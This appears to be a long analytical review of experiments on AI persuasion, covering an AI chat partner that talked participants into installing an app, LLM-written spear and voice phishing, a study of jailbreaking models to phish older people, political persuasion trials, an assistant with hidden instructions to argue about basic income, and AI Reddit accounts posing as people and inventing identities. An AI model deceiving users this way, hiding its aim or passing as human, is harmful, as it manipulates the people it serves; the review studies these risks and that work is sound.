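On the seventh day, the machine asked participants to try a productivity app. To prepare for this request, its character had mentioned two days earlier that a friend needed help improving the app. The human partner recommended a puzzle app on a different pretext.

Ten of the 22 participants complied with the machine (46 percent) and four with the human (18 percent). Both percentages come from the same 22 people, so the overlap between their 95 percent intervals (about 27 to 65 percent for the machine and 7 to 39 percent for the human) doesn't establish whether compliance differed between the two.

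A paired comparison takes this into account. It uses only the people who complied with one partner's request and refused the other's, because those who complied with both or neither provide no evidence about which partner was more persuasive. If the partners were equally persuasive, each person counted would be equally likely to have complied with either one. McNemar's exact test calculates the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

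Gressel and colleagues call the difference in compliance significant, but they report neither a test nor how many people complied with both partners. With totals of ten and four, there are five possibilities:

| Complied with both | Machine only | Human only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

In the first row, all six people who complied with only one partner complied with the machine. The probability of six coin tosses all landing the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. This is the only row with a significant result. It may well describe what happened, since people who agree to one stranger's request often agree to another's, but a single participant who complied only with the human would rule it out.

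The size of the effect is just as uncertain. The machine persuaded six more people, a difference of 27 percentage points. A rough 95 percent interval runs from 9 to 46 points in the first row and from −4 to 59 points in the last. The evidence is therefore stronger for greater trust than for greater compliance, although news coverage emphasized compliance more.

### From a free app to a fraud

Ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew, because of the time involved or a lack of interest. The machine's success rate among everyone enrolled would have been 31 percent if none of the ten had installed its app, and 63 percent if all of them had. The true rate is probably closer to 31 percent, since people who lose interest in a chat seldom do favours for the other person. The withdrawals affect the comparison between the partners less, because each one removed a participant from both sides.

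Gressel and colleagues write that the people who played the human partner had six hours of training but lacked a real scammer's months of practice and desperate motivation, and they expect real scammers to do better. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a machine beats an experienced fraudster, although Greenberg describes the human partner as an expert in romance scams. Gressel and colleagues also don't report how many people played the partner. If only two or three did, the result may depend heavily on how likeable they were.

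The different apps and pretexts are another problem, because some people who would help a friend test a productivity app have no interest in puzzles. The researchers told Greenberg that identical requests would have made participants suspicious. They could have kept the requests different and still avoided the problem by swapping the apps for half of the participants, so that each partner recommended each app equally often.

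No money was at stake. Trying a free app takes a few minutes, and participants knew they were in a university study, which the machine's character said was about to end. Some may have installed the app just to be helpful. Gressel and colleagues say that the 46 percent figure does not predict financial losses. The study also required participants to keep chatting every day, so it skipped the stage at which most targets of a real scam drop out.

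The results could also understate the danger. Real operations have months to build trust, and they select targets who are lonely and unsceptical. The researchers add that their participants were probably more digitally literate than typical victims. The 46 percent figure can't be converted into a rate of fraud, because nobody knows how much each factor would change it.

### A larger and shorter test of closeness

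*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 492 German students that tested whether a machine's words alone can create closeness. Participants answered a series of questions in about 15 minutes and read a partner's answers to the same questions. The partner was either a student or a character invented by a language model. The partners' answers had all been written in advance, so neither kind of partner could respond to the participant, remember anything or start a conversation.

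Participants then rated their closeness to the partner on a nine-step scale. When the questions were personal and participants believed the partner was human, closeness averaged 4.48 for the machine and 3.85 for the student, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation (p = 0.028). With small talk, the student scored higher, 4.33 to 3.82, but the difference was not significant. The researchers had predicted that humans would do better, especially on emotional subjects.

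The machine's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and relationships, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words. Participants also used slightly more of them when their partner was a machine. An agent that makes up personal details may therefore prompt users to share some of their own. But all the answers to the personal questions came from six students and six invented characters, and the students had written theirs quickly, so the difference might have disappeared with a more talkative group of students.

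Telling participants that their partner was an AI lowered average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, whether or not it was true. Closeness still grew during the exchange, so labeling an agent as an AI can weaken its appeal without removing it.

Kleinert and colleagues also planned to measure trust with a game played for real money, but 47.4 percent of participants handed over the maximum amount, which left too little variation to compare the partners. Requests that nearly everyone refuses cause the same problem. The app request avoided this problem because compliance was not close to zero or 100 percent.

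### Other ways to study long conversations

Some researchers have followed conversations for longer than a week or over several rounds, but with different aims. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) followed people who chatted with an AI companion for a month, then revealed its conversational strategies to them in stages during interviews. This can show how people's view of a chatbot changes once they understand it, but the companion made no test request comparable to the app. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants held five conversations with "an advisor" without being told that it was a language model or that it had been instructed to argue for particular answers, some of them wrong. This design can test whether people keep trusting an advisor after repeated bad advice.

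Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) built a system that keeps real scammers talking so that investigators can study their tactics. Because the scammers want the conversation to continue, how long they stay is a poor guide to how long an ordinary person would. Other researchers replace the victim with a second language model, which is cheap and harms nobody. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) uses this method and warns that such simulations cannot fully reproduce human behaviour. They are useful for cataloguing tactics, but they can't measure how often real people would comply.

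### Phishing experiments

In phishing, an attacker poses as someone legitimate to get people to click a link or hand over information. Spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient. Experiments with phishing emails can record what people do at work, though they don't involve a conversation, and can use far larger samples than conversational experiments.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) compared tailored and generic phishing emails in an experiment with 7,741 employees of a German university. The experiment was part of the university's security training, so employees knew that test emails would come at some point. Language models collected public information about the recipients and wrote tailored emails for about $0.03 each. For comparison, a security researcher spent up to seven minutes on each of 100 recipients.

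| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored by a human | 99 | 24 (24.2%) |
| Tailored by language models | 3,177 | 330 (10.4%) |
| Generic, written by a human | 1,918 | 79 (4.1%) |
| Generic, written by a language model | 1,735 | 65 (3.7%) |

Czybik and colleagues give the second rate as 10.0 percent of emails sent and conclude that tailoring by language models almost triples the click rate. But tailored emails could go only to employees with public information online, while most generic emails went to employees without any. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people with public information, who clicked more often, at about 7 percent for the machine-written version and 5 percent for the human-written one. Compared with these fairer baselines, tailoring multiplies the click rate by roughly one and a half to two.

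The human expert still did far better than the language models, but a smaller experiment found no such gap. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) divided 101 people into four groups. The click rate was 12 percent in the control group, 54 percent for emails by human experts, 54 percent for fully automated emails and 56 percent when a human assisted the machine. With about 25 people per group, however, a difference between two groups would have to reach nearly 30 points to stand out clearly from chance, so the equal rates don't rule out a sizeable advantage for either humans or machines. Czybik and colleagues also used only models they could run on their own computers and a brief web search, so a better-equipped attacker might exceed their 10 percent.

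Surveys that ask people what they would do are harder to interpret. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), people evaluating machine-written phishing emails said they would open the link in 36.9 percent of 1,436 responses. They had been asked to judge the emails and risked nothing by giving that answer.

The same caution applies to *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026), a study of 4,100 American adults. Each participant heard a recording or read a transcript, and 16.5 percent said they would or might comply. The share rose to 36 percent for a call from a relative in distress. That call used a cloned voice posing as the listener's sister, according to *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a summary of the study. These figures include people who were unsure, and nobody had to respond to a caller under pressure.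 The researchers see the main danger in the low cost of automation, not in superhuman persuasiveness, since an automated caller can be worth using even if it persuades fewer people than a human would.

### Experiments with older people

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Twelve volunteers (11 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 7 to 18 percent) clicked a link in at least one email. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study about emails and received up to three within a few days, which may have made them more cautious.

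The researchers describe the twelve as "compromised", but a click only opened a page explaining the study. They sent no human-written emails for comparison, so the experiment shows that machine-written emails can work on older people, but not that they work better than human-written ones.

An earlier experiment suggests how vulnerable older people already were to scams that didn't use AI. Researchers posed as a government agency and contacted 644 people, with an average age of 85.6, about a supposed leak of their data. Scimex's *How vulnerable are older people to online scams?* reports that 68.5 percent ignored the contact, 15.1 percent responded sceptically and 16.4 percent fell for it. Medical Xpress' *Scam awareness found to be best defense for older adults* (2023) adds that the contact included letters, emails and phone calls from a live agent, and that nearly three-quarters of those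 who fell for it gave personal information. That is about 12 percent of everyone contacted.

This 12 percent measures something different from the 11 percent who clicked on the machine-written emails. Giving personal details to a caller is a much more serious step than opening a link about free coffee, the bait in one of the emails. To learn whether a machine makes older people more vulnerable, researchers would have to randomly assign them to get the same request from a human or a machine.

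## Measuring how far one conversation shifts opinions

Some operators want people to support a policy or candidate rather than hand over data or money. Researchers can count how many people install an app, but they can learn people's opinions only by asking, and the answers change for reasons unrelated to the agent. Researchers studying political persuasion therefore survey participants before and after the conversation and compare the results with a control group's. Their experiments are also far larger than the WhatsApp experiment, because a ten-minute conversation with a language model costs little to run.

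### Before, after and compared with a control

Participants first rate how much they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chat with a language model whose system prompt tells it to argue for the statement, and rate the statement again. The control group has no conversation, or chats with a model about something unrelated to politics.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people rate the statement "Britain should build more nuclear power stations", and both average 40. Afterwards, the group that talked with the persuasive model averages 51 and the control group 42. The effect is 51 − 42, or 9 points. The first group rose by 11 points, but it would have risen by 2 without any persuasion, as the control group did, perhaps because answering a question twice makes people think about it.

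Adjusting for each person's first rating makes the estimate more precise, because first ratings usually predict final ones well. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, comparing only the final ratings gives a 95 percent interval of about ±2.6 points. If the correlation between first and final ratings is 0.9, adjusting for the first rating narrows the interval to about ±1.1 points.

An effect of nine points is the average movement along the scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Everyone may have moved nine points, or 18 percent may have moved 50 points and the rest not at all. To tell these apart, researchers have to count how many people crossed the midpoint of the scale.

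Researchers also pay participants to have the conversation, so the results show what an agent can do once it has someone's attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that one paid conversation with open persuasion shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, far more than eight weeks of hidden persuasion did.

### What makes a model more persuasive

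Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, led three of the main studies. The first, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from British adults. In the abstract, "participants" means responses. These came from 42,357 people, according to the supplement, since many took part more than once. Participants could stop after two exchanges, but the average conversation had seven and lasted nine minutes.

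A conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions by 2.9 points more than a 200-word message written by the same model, which shifted them by 6.1 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but that study was smaller and could more easily have missed a gap of this size.

Hackenburg and colleagues then compared several ways of making a model more persuasive and checked how each affected the accuracy of its claims. In the table, "open models" are ones that anyone can download and modify.

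| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.50 | 12.5 points lower |
| Picking the reply with the best predicted effect (open models) | 2.32 | 2.2 points lower |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 10 to 16 points lower in the most persuasive models |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 | Higher in open models |
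| Information about the user | 0.43 | – |
| Further training on persuasive conversations (open models) | 0.26 (not significant) | 4.9 points higher |

Post-training, the further training that makes a raw model usable as a chatbot, can also make it more persuasive. The two versions of GPT-4o in the first row were probably about the same size and differed in their post-training. For the second row, the researchers trained a separate model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the agent drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive.

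This method helped the small model Llama 3.1 8B the most. Hackenburg and colleagues report in the preprint that the model's effect on opinions rose from about 6 to 9 points, which is probably the source of the headline 51 percent gain from post-training. The small model then persuaded people at least as well as the older GPT-4o. Since many small models run on a laptop, an operator can have a persuasive agent that no AI company can monitor or switch off. The method added only 0.63 points to the effect of commercial models, which their developers had already trained heavily.

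The gain of up to 27 percent from prompting comes from the instruction to use facts and evidence. Models given that instruction shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Telling models only to be persuasive still worked better than having them appeal to the user's moral values or draw out the user's own views at length before arguing, two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners.

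Model size mattered less than post-training, and among commercial models the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. Information about the user mattered least. Some models received up to nine personal and political details and the user's own explanation of their opinion, but no form of personalisation added more than one point. An operator who wants to change political opinions therefore gains little from personal data about each user. Tailoring made a bigger relative difference to the phishing emails described earlier, perhaps because people only read an email if it looks relevant, whereas participants in a study are paid to read.

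### Persuasion and accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive worked mostly by making them state more facts, or claims that looked factual. Across the eight strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion.

The researchers checked 466,769 of these claims using a language model with web search, whose ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. This model rated 81 percent of the claims as more accurate than not. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made far more claims, but the share rated more accurate than not fell from 78 to 62 percent.

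The researchers also estimated how far an agent would shift opinions if an operator combined the most effective model, training and instructions. The estimated shift was 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Such an agent would make 22.5 claims per conversation, about seven of them inaccurate (30 percent), while the average agent in the study made 5.6 claims, about one of them inaccurate (16 percent).

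The false claims seem to be a by-product of this volume rather than the reason it persuades. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Further training on persuasive conversations made models more accurate without making them less persuasive. A developer could therefore probably reduce the falsehoods without making the agent much less persuasive. That would be good for public debate but of limited use as a defence, because a regulator who checks only whether an agent tells the truth would miss one that persuades effectively with accurate claims.

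### Voters and candidates

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied opinions about political candidates, which are harder to change. Before the 2024 US presidential election, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to talk with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations shifted preferences by two or three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that shift remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the study in *Nature*.

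Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports larger shifts among people who started out opposed: almost four points among Trump supporters, and up to ten among opposition supporters in Canada and Poland. Most Americans had made up their minds about Trump long before the experiment. The shift was more than ten points on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, which few people can have thought about as much.

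The researchers also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. The share choosing Harris was 3.1 points higher among those who had talked to the pro-Harris model than among those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. Because that gap combines the effects of two opposing models, the change from participants' own earlier answers is a better guide to what one campaign could gain from such an agent. By that measure, the pro-Harris model gained her 2.1 points and the pro-Trump model gained him 1.4. David Rand, a senior author, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

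*Nature* published the referees' reports as *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025). One referee doubted that a shift of two or three points would matter in an election full of competing messages, and suspected that people willing to chat with an AI were more open to its arguments. Another pointed out that a supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has changed their view very little. The figures on voting intentions partly answer the second objection, but nobody checked how participants voted.

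The evidence that facts cause the persuasion is also less consistent here. Instructing models to avoid facts and evidence cut the gain in intended votes for Canada's Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, from 7.2 to 2.5 points, but made no significant difference for his Liberal opponent or for either candidate in Poland. In all three countries, the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stick to the facts.

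Participants in these experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). An agent can therefore shift opinions without hiding its identity or purpose, so a label disclosing them offers only limited protection.

### The contest with human experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with groups of increasingly skilled and prepared people. Participants rated one of ten British policy proposals, chatted by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

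| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Received the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and some practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

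The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, and the best persuader in each group more skilled than the ordinary online workers won £1,000. None of the 275 people tested was statistically significantly more persuasive than the AI was on average. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

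During the coaching, the debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they made about 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be chance.

The rules of the contest may have made the humans less persuasive. They could not paste in text or start typing while their partner was writing, whereas staff in a real influence operation can use prepared answers. Participants also did not know their partner beforehand, and people may find a friend or their own doctor more persuasive than any stranger.

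Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. To change opinions for longer, an operator would probably have to keep talking to people. To influence a vote, it could instead reach them shortly beforehand.

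### When the AI had to write like a person

The AI in this contest did little to appear human. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. An agent posing as a person could not reply like that for long without arousing suspicion.

Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a restricted AI that had to write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long as the debaters did before sending them. The models followed length instructions only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target every day until the average came close to the debaters'. Some messages would still have been longer or shorter than intended.

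With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95 percent interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one, a loss of about 30 percent of the effect. The conversations had almost the same number of exchanges as before, so people did not leave sooner.

The most likely explanation is that the restricted AI had room for fewer claims. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 without the limits. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well they felt understood fell by only about half as much.

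Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. A correlation between 13 averages can have other causes, so the experiment that randomly assigned participants to the restricted AI is stronger evidence. But the restriction changed both length and speed, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

It also does not show why the number of claims matters. Each claim may persuade people a little more, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Participants were poor at spotting the false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with whether people felt their partner had lied (0.05).

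The limits also made the AI seem more human, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale. An operator must therefore choose between an agent that seems human and one that can overwhelm people with information. The agent in the WhatsApp experiment wrote short, casual messages after a delay, much like the style that made the AI lose its lead here. Results from chatbots that are openly AI and write long replies therefore probably overstate how far an agent posing as a person could shift political opinions in a single conversation.

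But even with that loss, the AI was level with some of the world's best debaters, who had done about 16 hours of paid preparation. A debater can hold roughly four such conversations an hour, or about £7 each at the study's basic rate of £30 an hour. A program can hold many at once, and waiting a minute and a half between messages adds almost nothing to the operator's costs. For an operator who wants to reach a whole electorate, this difference in scale and cost matters more than a lead of four points.

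The limits might also weaken an agent less over a longer period. An agent that writes slowly runs out of time in a 14-minute chat, but over a week it could spread 37 claims across dozens of short messages. The researchers did not test this, or whether participants took the restricted AI for a person. They also tested the limits only on opinions about policy, and an agent trying to get people to do something may depend less on facts.

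### From opinions to donations and petitions

The last part of the contest measured donations. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

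Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is uncertain, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly lie between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more reliable, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1. Four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. The AI wrote at full speed and length in this part, so the result does not show whether an agent posing as a human fundraiser would still outperform the canvassers.

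*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments on action, with 14,779 British adults. The models tried to get participants to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons and child poverty, and were instructed not to reveal this aim. Signing also meant disclosing personal data, because participants had to open a separate website, enter their full name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

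Compared with a neutral conversation, the persuasive one raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It also raised donations slightly. In a task that took more effort, people could click up to 100 times to earn money for the organisation. The AI added only 2.3 clicks on average, and the effect was no longer significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. An agent's success in getting quick signatures is therefore weak evidence that it could get people to do something demanding.

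The researchers found no sign that the versions of the agent that changed opinions most also collected the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few versions to compare, the 95 percent intervals are wide (about −0.5 to 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.8), so a moderate link remains possible. Because these figures compare versions of the agent rather than individual participants, they don't show whether participants who changed their minds were more likely to sign.

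Other results make it more plausible that the effects on opinion and action really differ. Instructing the model to provide facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it produced the smallest rise in signatures, 16.2 points. The largest rise, 23.7 points, came from letting the model choose among all the strategies, which included asking for small commitments and helping people plan when and how to act. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures increased mainly among those who already had.

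An operator who wants signatures or money may do best to find people who already sympathise and prompt them to act. Personal data could be more useful for choosing those people than for tailoring arguments to them. An agent that barely changes anyone's opinion may still get many people to act, so anyone testing an agent that might ask users to do something should measure directly whether they do it.

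## Estimating influence on users outside the laboratory

Participants in the persuasion experiments had agreed to discuss a subject the researchers chose. Outside the laboratory, an operator has to find people and then bring up the subject. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's success in studies has not carried over to the real world. Two field experiments help to explain why. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built their own chatbot for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, and the University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on Reddit.

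### From one conversation to a population

An operator's effect on a population is the product of three quantities:

change in supporters = people reached × share exposed × shift per exposed person

The people reached are those who use the agent or receive messages from it. The share exposed is the fraction of them who encounter the persuasive content. The shift per exposed person is the average change this content causes, compared with what would have happened without it.

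Suppose an assistant has ten million adult users and its operator tells it to favour a ballot proposal. If 30 percent of users see the argument and support among them rises by two percentage points, the proposal gains 10,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.02, or 60,000 supporters. Someone who assumed that every user saw the argument and applied a ten-point shift from a laboratory study would predict a gain of one million.

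Counting accounts, downloads or views overestimates reach. One person may have several accounts, other accounts belong to bots, and some users can't vote in the country concerned. An operator without an existing audience also has to recruit one. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million American voters to offer them a chatbot and paid surveys, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand.

Estimates of exposure are usually wrong because they count everyone who uses an agent as having heard its message. Estimates of how much opinions shift are too high when they come from a survey taken straight after a long, paid conversation, because much of the effect fades. The people studied may also differ from those who bring up politics with a chatbot on their own, who are probably the most politically engaged and whose opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

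### Eight weeks with a hidden purpose

Velez and colleagues directly measured the combined effect of exposure and persuasion. Their chatbot was a general assistant with web search, and participants could import their preferences from the chatbot they already used. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the new chatbot through paid tasks such as planning a trip. In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

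| Group | People | Assistant during the eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden persuasion | 1,422 | Argued against the user's view when it saw an opening | Neutral topic |
| One open conversation | 632 | Unmodified | Argued openly against the user's view |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | Neutral topic |

The subject was universal basic income, a regular, unconditional government payment to everyone. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money. The assistant had hidden instructions to mention it briefly, at most once per conversation and only where it fitted.

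Participants knew that the assistant was a machine. They had also agreed to a study in which they might encounter persuasive information, so only the assistant's specific purpose was hidden.

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to encounter the subject of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then gave all three groups a daily economic news story and suggestions for conversations about the economy. By the end, 60 percent of the hidden-persuasion group had encountered at least one mention of basic income. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

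Even the 60 percent includes mentions in which the assistant did not argue the side the researchers had assigned to it. Arguments against basic income, for example, often began by acknowledging its benefits. Only 44 percent of the group had a conversation in which the assistant clearly argued its assigned side.

An operator promoting a candidate would have had fewer opportunities. Only about 0.7 percent of conversations on the platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections, although the elections were at most a few months away. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September. Users asked for a voting recommendation in about one conversation in 10,000.

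The 2,566 people who answered the final survey gave these results, with 95 percent intervals in brackets:

| Outcome | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
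| Rise in feeling that the assistant was trying to persuade (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The researchers call the 0.034 statistically significant, but only just. Their planned one-sided test, which checks only for movement in the intended direction, gave a p-value of 0.025. An ordinary two-sided test would put the result at the 0.05 threshold. None of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected an effect.

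In the third row, support for a payment of $1,500 a month counts as a vote in an imaginary referendum. The interval for hidden persuasion includes zero, so the experiment does not show that the persuasion would have gained any votes. But the interval also extends to almost four points, enough to decide a close election.

For an assistant with ten million users like these, one percentage point would mean 100,000 more supporters, with a plausible range from a loss of 160,000 to a gain of 370,000. Applying the result of the open conversation to all ten million would predict 2.1 million more supporters.

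### Why the hidden persuasion did so little

The figure of 0.034 is an average over the whole group, including the 40 percent who never encountered the subject. If the hidden instructions had no effect on those people, the average shift among the other 60 percent was 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations.

Velez and colleagues use a stricter definition of exposure, counting only conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side. Among people who answered the final survey, assignment to hidden persuasion raised the share who had such a conversation by 51 percentage points. With this definition, they estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, with an interval from zero to 0.136, under the further assumption that the vaguer mentions had no effect.

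Both estimates are far below 0.36. If everyone exposed had moved as much as people did in the open conversation, the group's average shift would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. Low exposure therefore explains roughly a factor of two of the gap, and the weaker effect of each exposure explains another factor of five. An operator who exposed every user would get only about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation.

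The two models that ran the assistant were themselves persuasive enough. In a separate test before the launch, a single conversation about basic income shifted attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5.

The exposures were probably weak partly because they were short. When the assistant raised basic income, the sentences naming it typically came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The effect probably also faded, since some participants answered the survey weeks after their last exposure. Among people whose conversations had given the assistant an opportunity to raise the subject in the previous 24 hours, the estimated shift per exposed person was 0.14. But the researchers thought of this comparison afterwards, and people's own use of the chatbot determined who was in that subgroup.

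The researchers used conversations from before the experiment to predict how often each participant would give the assistant a chance to persuade them. The third with the highest predictions had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the lowest, but their opinions did not shift further.

An earlier test on the same platform suggests that hiding the purpose was not the main obstacle. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had hidden instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and by the final survey it was 0.03 and no longer significant. Hidden persuasion can work, at least for a few weeks, if something makes the user discuss the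 subject.

An operator could try to influence users more strongly, but users noticed even the restrained version. They were slightly more likely than the control group to call the chatbot biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. However, they sent about as many messages as everyone else, so the commercial damage appeared only in their stated intentions.

Some features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. Basic income was an easy subject, and the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. But the assistant had no special training in persuasion, and the consent form may have made people wary. A company that trained a model to persuade, or chose its sources to favour one side, might achieve more. The initial effect was so small that the researchers cancelled a planned follow-up, so nobody knows whether it lasted.

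### AI accounts posing as people on Reddit

The Zurich researchers tried to persuade people on the forum r/ChangeMyView who did not know about the study. Posters there award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view, even in part. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous draft summary, describes how they tried to earn deltas with AI-written replies between November 2024 and March 2025.

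The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the language models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. The community-aligned condition used a model further trained on comments that had earned deltas.

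The system drafted 16 replies to each post, and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher then checked the winning reply for harmful content, and the reply usually appeared within about an hour of the post. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but left out those later deleted, which reduced the sample to 478.

| Replies | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
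|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13 to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12 to 23% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5 to 14% |
| Human | 2.7% | 2 to 3% |

The researchers concluded that their accounts were three to six times as persuasive as humans. Knowing the poster's personal details made no clear difference, which fits the small effect of personalisation in the laboratory.

The accounts often invented personal details to support an argument. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments and found that 43 percent claimed a first-person identity, such as a profession or an experience. The public data do not show which condition each comment belonged to, so outsiders cannot tell how much the invented details helped in each condition. The experiment's results also can't show how much posing as human contributed, because the researchers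 never posted comments openly labelled as AI for comparison.

### How well the Reddit result holds up

The study randomized which kind of AI reply a post received, but not whether a human or an AI replied. Human commenters chose which posts to answer and how much effort to make, so their average includes people who quickly wrote a couple of sentences. The AI's average comes from replies that were each the best of 16 drafts, on posts that a filter selected because they required no recent knowledge.

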